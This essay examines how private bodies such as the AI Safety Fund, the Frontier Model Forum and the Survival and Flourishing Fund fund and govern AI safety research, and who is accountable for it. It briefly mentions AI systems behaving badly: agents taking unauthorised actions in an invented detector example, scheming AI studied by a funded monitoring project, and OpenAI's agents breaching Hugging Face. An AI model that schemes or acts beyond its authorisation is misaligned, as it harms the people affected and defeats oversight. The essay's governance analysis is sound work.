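# How Non-State Groups Fund and Govern AI Safety Work, and Who Answers for It

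## What it means for a private group to fund and govern AI safety work

AI safety work is research, testing, tool-building and investigation meant to find or reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence systems. Government institutes do some of it. Much of the rest happens at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), universities, and small, grant-funded research organisations. The money often passes through a private body in which several people or organisations share authority. Competing companies may pay into a joint fund. Donors may pool their giving and let a panel choose the projects. A charity may control a developer, a trust may pick some of a developer's directors, and a foundation may look after software that rival firms use. In a few organisations, holders of a tradable digital token vote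 on what to fund.

The private groups that fund and govern AI safety work are unelected, but their decisions affect which dangers researchers study and whose test results count. They have to judge what a project is worth, what else the same money would buy, and when to stop paying. They also depend on the work being technically correct, meaning that it does what its developers claim, and only evidence can settle that. A board can vote to buy a detector of misbehaving AI systems, but it needs evidence to know whether the detector works.

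### Who pays, who checks and who can stop

Safety work of this kind involves five roles, and a lot depends on how many of them the same person or group holds. The payer supplies the money. The commissioner decides what work to order, from whom and to what specification. The performer does the work, and the technical checker examines whether the result is correct. Someone may also hold stop power, which is the authority to halt a payment, a project or a release, not just to object to it.

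A donor who picks projects both pays for the work and commissions it, which is normal. Combining other roles is riskier. A performer who checks their own work tends to miss the same things twice, and a checker whom the performer hires and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on institutional control of frontier AI, reduces the test of independence to who can fire the checker and who pays the checker's pension. It also borrows a stricter test from an engineering standard for verifying software, which requires checkers to have all three of their own technical team, their own managers and their own budget.

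The power to stop a project is the role most often missing. Outside evaluators can mostly just inspect AI companies' work, warn about it and publish their findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this is also true of the newly promised embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. Inside the companies, executives tend to make the final decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. OpenAI's policy let its leadership make all final decisions without the company's safety advisory group, although the board could reverse them. Most of the policies hedged their promises to pause development with phrases such as "may consider". All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.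 The study covers only written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

Formal authority can also fail when a group tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, then reinstated him within days.

### To whom, for what, with what consequence

Most writers on AI governance now start from a definition of accountability that comes from public administration. It is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than responsible or open. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional tribunal.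 The consequences need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them in every case, but they must be possible. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information.

For any decision about safety work, we can ask who the decision-maker must answer to, what they must answer for, and what happens if their account is poor. Kun (2025) uses much the same test in *Can AI be Accountable?*, which requires that the forum that receives the account be able to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. What the decision-maker must answer for includes a standard as well as a subject, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, includes the standard as a separate required element. A fund may have to account for its spending without having to account to anyone for the quality of the research it paid for.

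Accountability is easily confused with transparency and control. Transparency helps a forum, but publishing a report does not create one. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and incentives that work beforehand, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at what someone has done. A reviewer may therefore be able to block a payment without having to explain a failure to do so, while a board may have to explain a payment that nobody had the power to block.

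Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose officials answer to parliaments, courts, audit offices and ombudsmen. A private fund answers to far fewer such bodies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to six arrangements. He rated American regulation of AI medical devices "strong" because manufacturers submit evidence, advisory committees question it, and the regulator can order recalls. He rated the voluntary commitments of frontier developers "failing" because the companies choose what to disclose, justify themselves to no one, and face no body that can penalize them. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's ratings, and the point about penalties now needs qualifying. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though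 it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

### The legal forms it can take

The law provides some of the missing forums, most familiarly through the duties of company directors. Several AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. But the purpose creates no duty to the people it is meant to help, as the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018) already specified. Only fairly large shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Section 367 of the Delaware Code (2023) requires plaintiffs to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million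 if that is less.

Charities have no shareholders to hold them accountable, so government does part of that job. In the United States, a state's attorney general can typically investigate a charity and go to court over misused assets. The Charity Commission does similar work in England and Wales. These regulators look mainly for self-dealing and spending outside the charity's purposes, so they would rarely look into a charity that funded a badly designed safety test in good faith.

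Contracts are more precise, because the payer can write down what the performer must deliver and refuse to pay for less. But Rosenbacke and colleagues, discussing contracts that would let an outsider halt a developer's work, point out that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a company facing a very costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere.

A private group can also be liable for harm to people who have no contract with it. The closest precedent for a private body that sets safety standards is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, decided in New Jersey in 1996. A patient who had received contaminated blood sued the association, a private, tax-exempt body that led the industry in setting standards. The state's health department had accepted the association's inspections in place of its own. According to LexPlug's case brief, *Snyder v. American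 Ass'n of Blood Banks*, the court held that the association had breached a duty of care by failing to recommend surrogate testing, which screens donated blood for indirect signs of risk. The court also denied it charitable immunity because standard-setting, accreditation and lobbying were not exclusively charitable work.

Other judges have been more protective of the association. A dissenting opinion in the case, filed in one database as *William v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*, argued that the association owed patients only a duty to act in good faith and should not be liable for mere negligence, because it regulated blood banks almost as a government would. In N.N.V., a similar suit against the same association, a California court found no duty of care at all, chiefly because it doubted that the harm had been foreseeable, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000). A private standard-setter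 in AI could not be sure which of these views a court would adopt.

### How money and evidence come apart

A funder's decision can conflict with the best technical assessment of the work. A funder may reject sound work. This conflict is the hardest to detect, because a study that nobody funded leaves no results to examine, and a funder seldom has to justify a rejection to anyone who could penalise it. A funder may also support unsound work out of haste or friendship, or because the person who checked it lacked skill or access. In that case, someone can at least examine the work later.

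A correct finding also sometimes changes nothing because acting on it would require large sacrifices. Giving someone the power to stop the work does not solve this by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial supervisor had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, though never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Lastly, work can meet a specification that is wrong. In the blood case, the association's standards did not require the surrogate test, so a blood bank could have followed them exactly without running it, and everyone involved could have truthfully reported compliance.

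### An invented example

In an invented example, five funders together pay $2 million for software that detects unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The contract requires it to detect at least 95% of these actions. The contractor tests the software on 500 cases and reports that it detects 490, or 98%. A reviewer notices that the tests omit one type of unauthorised action, adds 50 cases of it, and finds that the software detects only 20 of them, or 40%. This brings the total to 510 of 550, or 92.7%, which is below the required rate. The board votes to pay $600,000 for a repair that would take three months.

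The 92.7% depends heavily on how many new cases the reviewer happened to add. At the same detection rates, adding 27 cases instead of 50 would have left the total just above 95%, and adding 100 would have lowered it to about 88%. The 40% is more reliable. With a sample of only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 28% and 54%, but that whole range is far below the threshold. Misbehaving agents also do not draw their actions at random from a test set, so if most of the trouble in practice is of the omitted type, the software will miss most of it.

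What went wrong depends on the wording of the contract. If the 95% referred to the agreed set of 500 cases, the contractor has delivered, the funders owe the money, and whoever wrote the specification is at fault. If it covered unauthorised actions in general, the software failed, and the board has paid for unsound work after setting aside a correct finding because of the cost of repairs.

The board still has a case, because software that catches 98% of the familiar types may be worth having now rather than in three months, and $600,000 might reduce more danger if the funders spent it elsewhere. The board is entitled to make those judgements about money, but not to record the threshold as met or to let the people who install the software think it catches every type equally well.

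A majority of the board could have stopped the payment. A single funder could have stopped it only if the agreement among the five funders gave each a veto. The reviewer, who found the fault, could have stopped it only if payment required the reviewer's signature, and an ordinary advisory arrangement does not include that condition.

The board owes the funders an account of the spending, and a dissatisfied funder can leave before the next round. If the funders sit on the board, the same people give and judge that account. The contractor answers to the board under the contract, but if the board paid after seeing the reviewer's result, it has weakened any later complaint. A company that installs the software and suffers harm has no contract with the funders. It would have to sue for negligence, and the New Jersey and California rulings conflict. Quite possibly, nobody outside the board could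 make anyone explain the vote.

### A named person, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control in a way that excludes arrangements like this one. In their view, control exists only if people or institutions that outsiders can identify are able to spot a serious fault, contest the decision, and block, halt or restrict the action before it is too late to make a difference. Those people or institutions must also be accountable if they fail to use this power when they should. Warnings, audits and published reports do not amount to control under this definition. In the invented case, the reviewer could detect the problem and challenge the decision, and the board could prevent the action, but it is doubtful that anyone was accountable for failing to prevent it.

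Under one proposal, builders, funders, regulators and users of frontier AI would say publicly who can say no. Each answer would have to name a person with defined authority, not just a committee or a job title, and give the date the arrangement took effect. It would also have to include a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it would have to identify a stop mechanism that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. "Our board takes technical review seriously" meets none of these requirements. The five funders could pass by naming the person who owns payment decisions, dating the rule on disputed test results, counting the payments that changed after review, and stating whether they had ever withheld one.

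The obvious objection is that naming one person as responsible can hide the failure of a whole institution. Bovens calls the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. In the example, different people drafted the specification, chose the 500 cases and summarised the review for the board, and five funders left no money for repairs. If the chair is named as responsible and resigns, all of these arrangements may remain unchanged.

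Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming an owner is meant to stop committees from obscuring who is responsible for a decision, and that one person should not carry the blame for everyone. They also want a record, started before the decision takes effect, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. A serious failure would lead to a public review of both the institution's and the owner's conduct, which would judge how people made the decision rather than how it turned out. They concede that complex failures cannot always be traced to one person, and that too much personal exposure pushes people towards the choices that are easiest to defend.

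This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on parts of the scheme that do not exist yet. In their design, an independent supervisor reads the full record, while the public sees a summary that includes the owner's name. The first step they ask for is publication alone, without a supervisor, which would give outsiders the name without most of the evidence needed to look past it. The proposal is also untested. The paper offers its fifty historical precedents as illustrations, not proof, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

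The test's requirement to name a single owner also suits a voting board rather badly. If five members have equal votes, it would be inaccurate to name one of them as the person who decided. Recording how each member voted, and whether each had read the reviewer's result beforehand, would not strictly follow the test but would give an outsider more information.

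## Pooled company money in the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest real counterpart to the five funders in the invented example. Four rival developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors set it up in October 2023 with just over $10 million. An outside administrator ran it at first, but the companies' own association now runs it and appears to be spending the last of the money.

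### Why rivals would share the bill

That association is the Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's *Our mission* page describes it as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6), the part of the American tax code for business leagues. Member firms fund it through fees, their representatives make up its operating board, and it does not lobby. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to helping to fund the Forum's safety efforts for at least three years.

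The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Judging by their job titles, four of the Forum's six board members work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. A board like this would need other people to judge whether research is sound.

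Competitors have a reason to fund research jointly because each can use the results regardless of who pays. Suppose a good test of biological risk costs $400,000 to build and saves each of four developers $150,000. No developer would buy it alone, but together they would save $600,000. However, each would gain more if the other three paid for it, and those three would still save more than they spent. The Forum's three-year commitment discourages its members from leaving the payment to others, but it does not cover the fund. Amazon and Meta are not on the fund's list of supporters, though their safety teams can use the tests it paid for.

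Companies this rich probably pool their money mainly for reasons other than saving it. A shared test lets outsiders compare models, and people are more likely to believe a result if someone other than the developer wrote the test. A disaster involving one company's model would also damage the others. A less flattering motive is that funders have some influence over which dangers get studied.

### From invitations to open calls

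The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) names Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the first donors besides the companies, but does not give each contributor's share. Meridian, an American non-profit consultancy that had worked mostly on subjects like climate, food and public health, would administer the fund under the name Meridian Prime, drawing on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies. An advisory board with a range of perspectives would help guide the fund's strategy.

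The launch announcement promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first grants went to researchers the fund had approached. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, calls them "solicited grantees". They were to develop ways of evaluating frontier models, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The round came to $4 million for 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. Inviting applicants is quick and makes sense when few people have the skills, but outsiders can't tell who else might have done the work better.

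The AI Safety Fund began holding open competitions in late 2024. Its request for proposals on cybersecurity, *RFP* (2024), was open from 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and offered between $350,000 and $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Its biosecurity *RFP* (2024) ran in parallel, and the fund expected to support eight to ten projects across the two fields. In December it opened a third competition with its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which had a limit of $500,000 and also covered ways of authenticating AI-generated media.

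The calls described in some detail the research the fund wanted. They suggested, for example, "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. Applicants could propose other topics within each field. Evaluators would judge proposals on eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. The calls gave no weights for these criteria, so applicants could not know how far a strong technical plan would make up for, say, a weak plan for sharing the results.

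The peer review criterion matters most for technical correctness. It required applicants to explain how they would get feedback from other researchers and how the wider scientific community would validate their findings. This leaves the funded researchers to arrange the checking of their own work. The calls do not mention the fund itself examining the finished work.

The AI Safety Fund received more than 100 proposals and funded 11. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, gives the total as more than $5 million. The annual report gives it as more than $5.2 million, an average of roughly $470,000 per project. The announcement does not break the total down by project.

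Several grantees work on biological risk. The California Institute of Technology is developing a detector for a class of protein-based threats, Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biosecurity, and FutureHouse is writing benchmarks for AI-designed experiments. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. In cybersecurity, Morgan State University is comparing people's performance with and without AI tools, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating agents that can operate a computer. Nemesys Insights is running another study, which combines a benchmark with a measure of how much AI improves people's performance.

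The remaining four have less to do with misuse by outsiders. Apollo Research is building monitors for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. FAR.AI is measuring what it calls the gap between safety and adversary in language models. The Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto are both studying how to keep order among many interacting AI systems. None of the 11 titles mentions authenticating AI-generated media, although the annual report lists synthetic content among the risks the round addressed.

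### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio had already received money in the first round for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum singles out in its annual report. The test measures how well an AI model can help someone troubleshoot practical laboratory work with viruses. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, from June 2025, it has 322 expert-validated questions with original photographs and microscope images. The questions concern methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the dataset.

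The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how developers use the test when they release a model. It counts 279 questions in the full test but covers only the 107 that need no images. Human experts scored 21.1% on those 107, which shows that the questions are hard even for specialists. The report places Beam, a new AI model, among the highest-performing models. With only 107 questions, a score of 40% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. A text-only score also can't safely be compared with a score on the full test.

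The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A person may get excellent advice from a model and still fail in the lab. The Forum is paying for a separate study of that problem with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. In the study, novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet.

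The fund's money seems well spent on the test, since developers now report scores on it. But the fund's grants bind the researchers who sign them, and nothing in its calls for proposals requires a developer to act on a bad result. Each company still decides what score would make it delay a model or add safeguards.

### The administrator closes

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down after 28 years, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a decline in upcoming work and the funding environment for American non-profits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September. Nothing in its notice suggests a dispute over the AI Safety Fund.

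More than 100 applicants were waiting for an answer at the time of the closure. The Forum took over the fund and made the awards in November, about ten months after the deadlines. The funded projects could last at most a year. The Forum's announcement cites "a rigorous review process" but does not say whether Meridian's evaluators had finished scoring the proposals or whether the Forum changed their ranking.

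The transfer removed the only organisation between the companies and the researchers studying their models. Under Meridian, the calls for proposals stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not disqualify a proposal. The Forum's staff may well keep to that, but they answer to a board drawn from the companies, on which the philanthropic donors have no seats.

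In its notice of the move, the AI Safety Fund said the new arrangement was an advantage because the Forum has close connections to leading developers and can match research spending to emerging safety priorities, but a critic would object to the arrangement for the same reasons.

### What outsiders can find out

The calls linked to a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement. Applicants had to satisfy the policy and confirm that they could sign the agreement. The Forum did not say in its later announcement whether the policy still applied after the transfer. The policy would need at least some revision, because a rule for an outside administrator does not settle what should happen when the administrator's own board members work for the companies under study.

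Neither the calls nor the announcement names a reviewer. The cybersecurity call still has a page heading from draft terms of reference for technical review, dated May 2024, which suggests that Meridian had at least begun to write rules for reviewers. There is less evidence of the promised advisory board. In April 2024 the Forum still expected an advisory committee to help decide how to share results, but its annual report mentions no such body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* had also promised an advisory board for the Forum itself, but the annual report lists only the company representatives.

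The Forum promised in April 2024 that research outcomes would be publicly available. Later calls for proposals favoured open-source release but let applicants argue for restricted access where openness could cause harm. By June 2025, Nemesys Insights had completed a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing bacterial risks. In its annual report that December, the Forum said the dataset was still awaiting a review of whether it was too dangerous to release. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will decide whether and when to release the results of the laboratory study of novices.

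There are good reasons to hold back dangerous biological information, but a funder could use the same procedure to suppress an embarrassing result. The calls do not guard against this with a rule on who may delay publication, for how long and on what grounds. Whether the funders may see results early would depend on the grant agreement.

The calls also describe no way to appeal a rejection, though applicants could ask questions before the deadline. Many research funders offer no appeal either. The lack of one matters more here because an applicant might reasonably wonder whether a proposal failed on its merits or because it would have embarrassed a member company, and neither the applicant nor anyone else could find out.

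### Whose questions get funded

The stronger worry about company money is that it determines which questions researchers study, before there are any results to suppress. The fund's rules give this worry some support, because they required projects to study deployed versions of frontier models. This excludes models that a company is still training or uses only internally, as well as the question of whether the company should have built them. Most of the second-round projects also concern what malicious users or misbehaving systems might do, and judging by their titles, none examines how the companies make decisions.

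But the rule about deployed models was in place by April 2024, when Meridian was in charge, and the topics of the second round also date from Meridian's time. Having an independent administrator therefore did not make the agenda independent. Because its topics date from that period, the second round is also little evidence of how the Forum would choose. Apollo Research's grant counts somewhat against the criticism too, since the funders would hardly welcome evidence that their models scheme.

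The case for developers' involvement rests on their knowledge, access and money. Knowledge is the best argument. The Forum's working group on biological risk brings company staff together with outside biosafety experts, and people who run safety tests professionally know which tests are missing. The argument from access is weak because the fund's calls offered grantees no access to undeployed models, and researchers could mostly have studied the deployed ones with funding from any source. The argument from money is also weak because philanthropists paid part of it, so developers are not the only possible source.

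AI developers could contribute what they know without choosing the grants. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution partly with carmakers' money, has separate committees to commission research and to review it. AI developers' influence over definitions may eventually matter more than their influence over grants, because some of them also plan to create a standards body for frontier AI.

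### Spending what is left

The fund shows no sign of being replenished. The Forum has described its size as both "over $10 million" and $12 million, and the two grant rounds total about $9.2 million. That would leave roughly $1 million to $3 million before administrative costs, enough for perhaps two to six grants of the recent average size. This estimate is slightly less certain because the executive director claims in the annual report that the Forum allocated more than $10 million through the fund, which exceeds the total for the two rounds.

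An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds. The current version omits the invitation, reserves the "remaining funds" for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, mentions no new contributions, and lists no news after December 2025. The Forum has not announced that the fund will close, and its members could add money at any time, but on this evidence they are spending it down.

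This also weakens the one sanction every funder had at the start, refusing to pay into the next round. The companies can still put pressure on the Forum through its board and their fees. The philanthropic donors have already given their money, and unless they attached conditions, they have little left to withhold.

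## Combining several judges' rankings in the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, one of the first donors to the AI Safety Fund, keeps far more control over the money he gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF recruits a panel of advisers, called recommenders, and uses software to turn their separate judgements into a list of grants. SFF began in 2019 and mostly supports work on AI risks. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes it as a "virtual fund". SFF organises the decisions, but the donor keeps the money until a grant is due.

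### One donor and twelve advisers

Tallinn was a founding engineer at Skype. He later led early funding rounds for DeepMind and Anthropic and is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Shapira was a recommender that year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show its giving rising from $2 million in 2019 to about $24 million in 2024. In the 2025 round, the last with complete results, recommendations totaled $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). For 2026, the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million and planned to announce the grants in the autumn.

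Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. Six worked on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with AI concentrating authority, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with AI concentrating wealth and power in a privileged few. Nine let SFF publish their names, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI.

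About 86% of the 2025 money went to work on AI, according to an automated check in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. The underlying estimate ranges from $28.1 million to $30.6 million (82% to 89%), depending on how one classifies mixed projects. SFF's own list of grants is consistent with this, since only a few of the large recipients work mainly on something else. One is SecureDNA, a biosecurity project for which SFF recommended $1.5 million.

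### From value curves to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. SFF says Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it.

The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* guarantees entry to the round only to applicants who have first received a speculation grant, a quick payment from one of several advisers who each have a budget to spend on their own judgement. A recommender can also add an application directly, but over 95% of the applications that earlier panels evaluated had received a speculation grant.

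The recommenders then give each project a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given how much the project already has. The curve normally slopes downwards, because a project spends its first money on whatever it needs most. In the 2021 version of the software, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would stop helping, and the shape of the curve in between.

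Next, the software simulates the grants that would follow from these curves. In 2021 it gave each recommender an imaginary budget, and they took turns giving $1,000 to whichever project they thought would benefit most. The recommenders met several times to discuss their disagreements and revised their curves as they went. They could also hold money back for a later round.

Tallinn draws a curve for each recommender showing how much he values passing the next dollar through them, and these curves determine the recommenders' budgets. He made some final adjustments to the grants in 2025, and SFF's funders can always decline to follow a recommendation.

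Tallinn's influence is clearest in how much money each track directed in 2025. SFF had expected the three Freedom Track recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million. They directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six on the Main Track. The three on the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, less than expected. SFF says that recommenders often funded projects outside their own track. That explains where the Freedom Track's money went, but not why Tallinn trusted its three recommenders with so much of it.

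### An example with two recommenders

Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $200,000 to divide among projects P, Q and R in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much each recommender values a project's first, second and third step. Which step a project is on depends on its total funding so far, regardless of who provided it.

| Project | Anna's values | Ben's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
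| P | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Q | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| R | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5 |

If they take turns, Anna gives her first $50,000 to P, which she values at 10, and Ben gives his to R, which he values at 9. On the second turn, Anna values P at 6 and Q at 5, so she gives to P again. Ben values R at 7 and Q at 5, so he gives to R again. P and R each get $100,000, and Q gets nothing.

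If the judges average their values, the four steps with the highest averages are P's first (5), Q's first (5), R's first (4.5) and Q's second (4). P and R each get $50,000, and Q gets $100,000.

Letting judges take turns choosing projects favors those that one judge loves, even if the others think them worthless, while averaging the judges' rankings favors projects that everyone quite likes. People who want a fund to take chances on unusual ideas tend to prefer taking turns, since a panel seldom agrees about them.

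But in this example both recommenders do better under averaging, by their own valuations. When they take turns, each gets a total value of 16 from the grants (10 + 6 for Anna, 9 + 7 for Ben). When they average, Anna gets 19 (10 + 5 + 4) and Ben gets 18 (9 + 5 + 4). Both would gain if they both moved their second step to Q, but each gains more by leaving Q to the other. The four developers who would all benefit from a shared biological test face the same problem. Anna and Ben could solve it by talking to each other, which is one reason the discussions matter.

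Averaging has a different weakness, which is that judges can gain influence by exaggerating. If Ben multiplied all of his numbers by ten, Q and R would get $100,000 each and P would get nothing. Doing so would not change the result under turn-taking, which depends only on how Ben ranks his own options.

SFF actually combines both methods. It makes the main allocation by turns, but in 2025 it added a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated thirteenth panellist whose curves average everyone else's. SFF weights the average to give each person equal influence, which should counter exaggeration like Ben's. It allocated $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, through this simulated panellist.

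The results look a little like the example, with the research group FAR.AI resembling Q and MIRI resembling P. FAR.AI's recommendation was $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the Synthetic Mean. MIRI's was $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean. However, MIRI may have received nothing from the Synthetic Mean only because other recommenders had already met most of its needs.

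The sketch also gives Anna and Ben equal budgets. In the real process, Tallinn sets each recommender's share, and he does so late enough that recommenders can't tell how much their favourites will get. The sketch omits matching pledges, which are promises to pay a project only if it raises money elsewhere. They made up $9.71 million of the 2025 recommendations. The software favours applicants who accept them because it counts the good that the outside money would do.

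### Thirty hours for two hundred applications

Even if a system combines judgements well, the judgements themselves may be poor. SFF tells its recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, which allows about nine minutes for each of the roughly 200 applications in the 2026 round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes that he has consistently spent more time than that, sometimes several times as much, and still feels short of time. He thinks SFF's grants are worthwhile overall, but writes that with so many applications "the process was clearly breaking down".

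Another recommender in the same round made a longer complaint in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). He thought he had read no application in full, partly because they were so long, and said recommenders often used AI summaries instead. He also thought some colleagues' curves misrepresented their own views. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could usefully spend more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of them after the critic objected.

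If errors like this are common, the mathematics of the S-process matters less than it appears to, because a curve entered by mistake affects how money is allocated as much as a considered one. This error came to light in the discussions only because somebody happened to look.

The head of the company that runs SFF replied that recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50. A recommender who spent 30 hours would still have little more than half an hour for each of those. He also said that recommenders divided up the deeper investigations, and that his staff would collect feedback after the round. The critic estimated that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

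### Who has to explain a grant

The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict, at least on the panel itself. In 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts at the first meeting and voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation, but had to stay out of the discussion and could not fund it. Mowshowitz writes that the core process has stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary stage.

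The rule barely reduces an applicant's chances of funding, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough. MIRI won its $1.6 million in a round where its president, Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both recommenders. Almost all of it came from the Freedom Track, to which neither belonged, and the remaining $46,000 could have come from any of the other four recommenders on the Main Track. These figures give no sign that either man broke the rule, but their fellow panellists were still judging MIRI.

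SFF publishes more about its grants than the AI Safety Fund does. It lists each grant's recipient, amount and the track that recommended it, but gives no reasons, and the stated purpose of nearly every grant is "general support". Some recommenders publish their own explanations. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) described organisations he thought worth funding and warned that he had been unable to seriously investigate every promising applicant. Such a guide gives one recommender's view, but nobody explains why the combined judgments led to the final result.

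Rejected applicants may learn even less. Under its 2026 rules, SFF promises to share its evaluations only with advisers, affiliates and other possible funders unless the applicant agrees to wider sharing. It does not appear to promise applicants any feedback. Rejections would also be hard to explain, because a project can go unfunded without anyone deciding against it. In the example, Q got nothing although both recommenders liked it.

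The system is weakest after grants are paid. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, nobody is responsible for tracking applicants from year to year, and most recommenders are doing the job for the first time. If an organisation applies again, a later panel may look at what it achieved, and SFF may show old applications to funders who want to judge the work in hindsight. But a grant for general support has no specification to check the work against, so building a detector that didn't work would not breach any condition of the grant. Readers of the funded research have to check for themselves whether it is correct.

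Recommenders answer to Tallinn, who can question them, reduce their share of the money and leave them out of the next round. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, but most of the pressure on them comes before a decision, and Tallinn can't judge them by later results unless somebody collects those results. Tallinn owes hardly anyone an explanation, because he is giving away his own money.

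Recommenders can at least publish criticism. One reader of the complaint said they could not recall a foundation's grantmaker ever publishing one like it. But another recommender, who endorsed the complaint, said SFF had suggested waiting to write about the problem that worried them most until it had settled its policy in September.

### A larger grantmaker with its own staff

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, takes the more usual approach of employing specialist teams to choose grants. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from early 2026, implies that Coefficient has given away roughly $4 billion in its history, across all causes.

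Coefficient can outspend SFF with a single grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI later brought in to help investigate its agents' breach of Hugging Face. That is more than SFF recommended for all its recipients in 2025, although a grant of that size may have to last several years. Coefficient has also launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build on it (*Open Thread 451*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Coefficient also announced that its biosecurity team alone expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026 (*Open Thread 428*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

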